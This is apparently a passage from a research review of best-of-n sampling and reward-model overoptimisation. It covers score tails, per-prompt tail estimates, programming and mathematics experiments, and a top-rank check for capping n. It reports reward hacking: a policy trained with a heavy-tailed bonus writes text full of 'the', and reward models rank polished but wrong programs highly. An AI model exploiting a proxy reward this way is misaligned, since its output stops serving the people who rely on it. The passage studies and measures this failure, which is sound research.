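The second row is ambiguous. A Hill estimate of 0.20 corresponds to a power law with ν = 5, and in the simulation grid every curve with 6 degrees of freedom turned down by n = 512. But the estimate depends on where the score's zero lies. For normal scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the top 1% give an estimate of 0.13. Subtracting one point from every score raises the estimate to 0.21, although the scores are still normal and best-of-n picks the same answers. So 0.20 is weak evidence of a power law, and Kwa and colleagues also considered it consistent with a light tail. They gave more weight to the text by Llama 7B-chat, because no realistic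 model writes uniformly random tokens.

Even the Llama sample differs from what best-of-n selects from, because it mixes continuations of many openings, whereas best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt. It also contains only 16,000 texts, so a fault that affects one text in 100,000 would be absent from it about 85% of the time.

To look further into the tail, the researchers searched for high-scoring inputs with an optimiser built to find adversarial prompts. The best string scored only two or three points above Starling's average for ordinary text. Llama's log-probability of writing that string was about −1,340, so best-of-n would need roughly 10^582 samples to find it. The search found no enormous scores, but it covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2,000 possible strings, so Kwa and colleagues do not rule out heavy tails.

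### What the score's tail leaves open

Kwa and colleagues call light-tailed scores a strong indication of light-tailed errors. If the noise is independent of gold, this is right. Let m be the median gold reward. An answer scores above t whenever its gold is at least m and its noise exceeds t − m, so

P(P > t) ≥ ½·P(Z > t − m).

The noise tail is then at most twice the score tail, shifted by a constant, so if the scores are light-tailed, the noise must be too. Heavy-tailed scores don't show that the noise is heavy-tailed, because the heavy tail can come from the gold reward.

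The inequality can fail if gold and noise are not independent. Both can have heavy tails that cancel in the sum, a case the researchers mention in a footnote and consider unusual. A more likely problem is that the noise is light-tailed but larger for bad answers. In one of the earlier examples, the scores were exactly normal and had a correlation of 0.80 with gold, but the gold gain was negative by n = 100.

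Best-of-n selection depends only on how the scores rank, so one can transform any continuous score to be exactly normal without changing which answer wins. Normal-looking scores are therefore compatible with every possible best-of-n curve, unless the noise is known to be independent on that particular scale. Training, by contrast, depends on the size of the score. When Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" added to its reward, the model ended up writing text full of "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion.

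If answers are right or wrong, two tails matter. Bayes' rule gives

odds of being right at score s = overall odds of being right × (density of right answers at s)/(density of wrong answers at s).

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* models best-of-n as a competition between right and wrong answers. If a fraction p of answers are right, n samples contain about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones, and best-of-n succeeds when the best-scoring right answer scores higher than every wrong one. For large n, the top score in each group approximately follows one of three limiting distributions, one of which is the Gumbel.

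Checkable answers allow a better tail test, because a wrong answer has a gold reward of 0 and its score is therefore pure noise. Gui and colleagues propose plotting the logarithm of the fraction of wrong answers that score above s, against s. If the noise is independent, a slope that keeps steepening suggests that gains continue as n grows, a constant slope suggests a plateau, and a flattening slope suggests that the gain is lost. The test needs many wrong answers to the same prompt, and the researchers did not attempt it on public data with 32 answers per prompt.

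### Tail estimates prompt by prompt

Tails also differ between prompts for the same reward model. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) computed a Hill estimate for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and the estimates varied widely. They use "heavy tail" in a different sense from the one used so far. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and model the chance that an answer scores within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). A large κ, which they call heavy, means that many answers score close to the maximum. At κ = 0.1, the pivot value in their plot of these estimates, answers within u/2 of the maximum are about a thousand times rarer than answers within u.

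Each estimate uses only the top 32 scores, so its sampling error is about 18% of its value even if the model is right. The estimates also describe only the proxy score, so a prompt with many scores near the maximum might have many excellent answers or many overrated ones.

Hsu and colleagues also measured best-of-n on school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, with three answering models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion. Correctness rose at first as n increased, but they report that it typically fell later, before n = 1,024.

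### Public pools: the failures are in code

Gui and colleagues found that such falls were rare at smaller n. They used PPE, a public collection from 2024 with 32 answers to each of about 512 prompts per task. The answers came from Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. The five tasks were competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), instruction following (IFEval) and Python programming (MBPP+). They tested 13 reward models, with 1.8 to 340 billion parameters, on all five tasks, giving 65 model-task pairs.

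For each pair, the researchers compared the average correctness of the four top-scoring answers with that of all 32. The top four did worse in 6 of the 65 pairs. All six were in programming, where 13 reward models were tested.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Top eighth minus average (points) | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
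| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Eurus is the only pair with a statistically supported rise and fall, and the 95% interval for its drop is 1.8 to 10.0 points. Skywork-Llama also rises and then falls, but its drop is less certain. For the other four pairs, selection makes results worse from the second sample on, so a single random program is the best choice.

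The ranking accuracy explains where the table divides. It is the share of pairs, one right and one wrong answer to the same prompt, in which the right answer scores higher. Best-of-2 differs from a random answer only when exactly one of the two samples is right. If this happens in a share D of pairs, and A is the ranking accuracy, then

V(2) − V(1) = D·(A − ½).

The two reward models above 50% therefore gain from a second sample, and the four below 50% lose. A test on pairs of answers is enough to identify those four, without a study of tails.

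The negative values in the third column also bear on whether the noise is independent. With independent noise, keeping only answers above a threshold never lowers average gold, so the top eighth cannot be worse than the average except by chance. This result depends only on ranks, so rescaling the scores cannot make the assumption hold. The losses for Starling, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron look too large to be chance, so their noise must depend on whether the program is right. Kwa and colleagues suspected this kind of dependence, but their tests could not have detected it. In those tests, the same Starling model's scores looked normal on text by Llama 7B-chat.

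A larger reward model helps only within the same family. Unlike their smaller versions, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 and the 34-billion-parameter Starling had no negative result in the top eighth, but Nemotron, the largest model, failed.

The same reward model can also be good for one answering model and bad for another. The eighth of Llama 3 8B's programs that Eurus scored highest was 13.0 points better than average, but for Claude 3 Haiku's programs, the top eighth was 12.7 points worse. For the other five reward models in the table, the difference from average also changed sign between answering models. A developer who switches to a new answering model may therefore need to test the reward model again.

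The wrong programs that reached the top were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and had three more lines. They were more likely to be valid Python and more often included a description of the function and explanatory prose around the code, but they were 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or assertions that test the code. Gui and colleagues describe these differences without claiming that they caused the high rankings, but the pattern fits a reward model that rewards presentation without running the program.

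The researchers also included a deliberately shallow scoring rule based on verbosity. The top eighth by this rule was worse than average on all five tasks, so the method can detect bad scorers outside programming.

### A controlled test on mathematics

A second experiment by Gui and colleagues used much larger pools. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school problems. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Only one of the resulting 16 curves had a statistically supported downturn, and it came from a reward model scoring without the question.

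The exception was Tulu-3 8B on the competition problems when it saw only the answer. Correctness peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The top 1% of answers were correct 3.1 points less often than average, but 5.4 points more often when Tulu saw the question.

The answer-only format removed the question, without which nobody can tell whether "42" is right. It also put the answer in the user's message instead of the assistant's reply, where it normally appears. Either change could have affected the results, so the researchers ran two controls that kept the usual layout of question and reply. One replaced the question with a fixed note, and the other replaced it with a question from a different problem.

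| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Ranking accuracy | Top 1% minus average (points) | Best n | Drop by n = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5, not supported |
| Answer only, as a user message | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Note in place of the question | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8, not supported |
| Question from another problem | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0, not supported |

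When a note replaced the question, Tulu had no more information about the problem than in the answer-only format, yet its curve had no supported downturn. The missing question is therefore not enough to explain the failure. The message layout is a plausible cause, but the experiment cannot confirm this because no condition kept the question and changed only the layout. The other reward model in the controls, a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model, still had its highest correctness at n = 256 when it saw only the answer.

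Some of the lost correctness could also come from solutions that Tulu scored highly but the checker could not read. The checker looked for a final answer in a marked box, and in the failing condition the top 1% of solutions had such a box 2.6 percentage points less often than the rest. The top 1% were also shorter and had fewer equations, so a preference for long answers does not explain the result.

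This failure also starts well below the extreme tail. The effect of an extra sample depends most on the calibration curve near quantile n/(n + 1), so a peak at n = 3 or 4 means the curve turns down at about the 75th to 80th percentile. Higher scores no longer meant better answers among roughly the top 20 to 25% of answers.

### The top-rank check

The third column of these tables shows the check that Gui and colleagues propose for deciding whether a large n is safe. It requires answers with known gold rewards. For each prompt, the check averages the gold rewards of the top-ranked answers by proxy score and subtracts the average gold reward of all answers to that prompt. The mean of these differences over prompts should be clearly positive. In the jointly normal case, it equals ρσ_G times the top group's average proxy score in standard deviations. For the top eighth of the running example,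 this is 0.6 × 1.65, or 0.99.

To test the check, the researchers split the prompts of each model-task pair into halves. If the check was negative on one half, they used that half to choose a cap on n, then measured on the other half how much the cap improved correctness over best-of-32. Each half served once for choosing and once for testing, which gives 130 cases. In nine of them, the cap chosen on one half gave a statistically supported gain on the other. Eight of these were in programming and one was in GPQA.

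They then tested how well various measurements on the first half predicted these nine cases. They scored each measurement by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rank check | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Ranking accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
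| Spread of the score's upper tail | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The check did not do significantly better than ranking accuracy. The difference of about 0.01 in AUC amounts to about a dozen of the 1,089 comparisons between the nine bad cases and the 121 harmless ones. The nine bad cases are also not fully independent, since the two halves of one model-task pair share a reward model and a task. The spread of the scores, which needs no gold rewards, did worse than guessing, although its interval includes 0.5. This supports the argument that a score's tail alone gives little information about best-of-n.

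Ranking accuracy does well here because the reward models with bad top ranks also rank badly overall, but that need not always hold. In one of the simulations with noise that narrows as gold rises, the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly and the curve still turned down. In such a case, only a measurement of the top-ranked answers can give a warning, and only if it covers a small enough fraction of them. In the made-up calibration curve from the first section, answers are right 52.5% of the time overall, 70% of the time in the top eighth, and only 30% of the time in the top 1%. A check on the top eighth therefore gives a reassuring +17.5 points, while a check on the top 1% gives −22.5 points. The fraction checked has to be roughly 1/n, for the n that a developer plans to use.

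Caps chosen this way raised correctness by 9.2 points on average in the six bad programming cases and by 0.85 points over all 65 pairs. A softer rule, which picks answers with a probability that rises with their rank, did about as well.

The size of the pool limits all these tests. A pool of 32 answers per prompt is too small to examine the top 1% for a single prompt, and adding prompts does not change that. The earlier proof about finite pools also shows that a good result on these pools guarantees nothing for n above 32.
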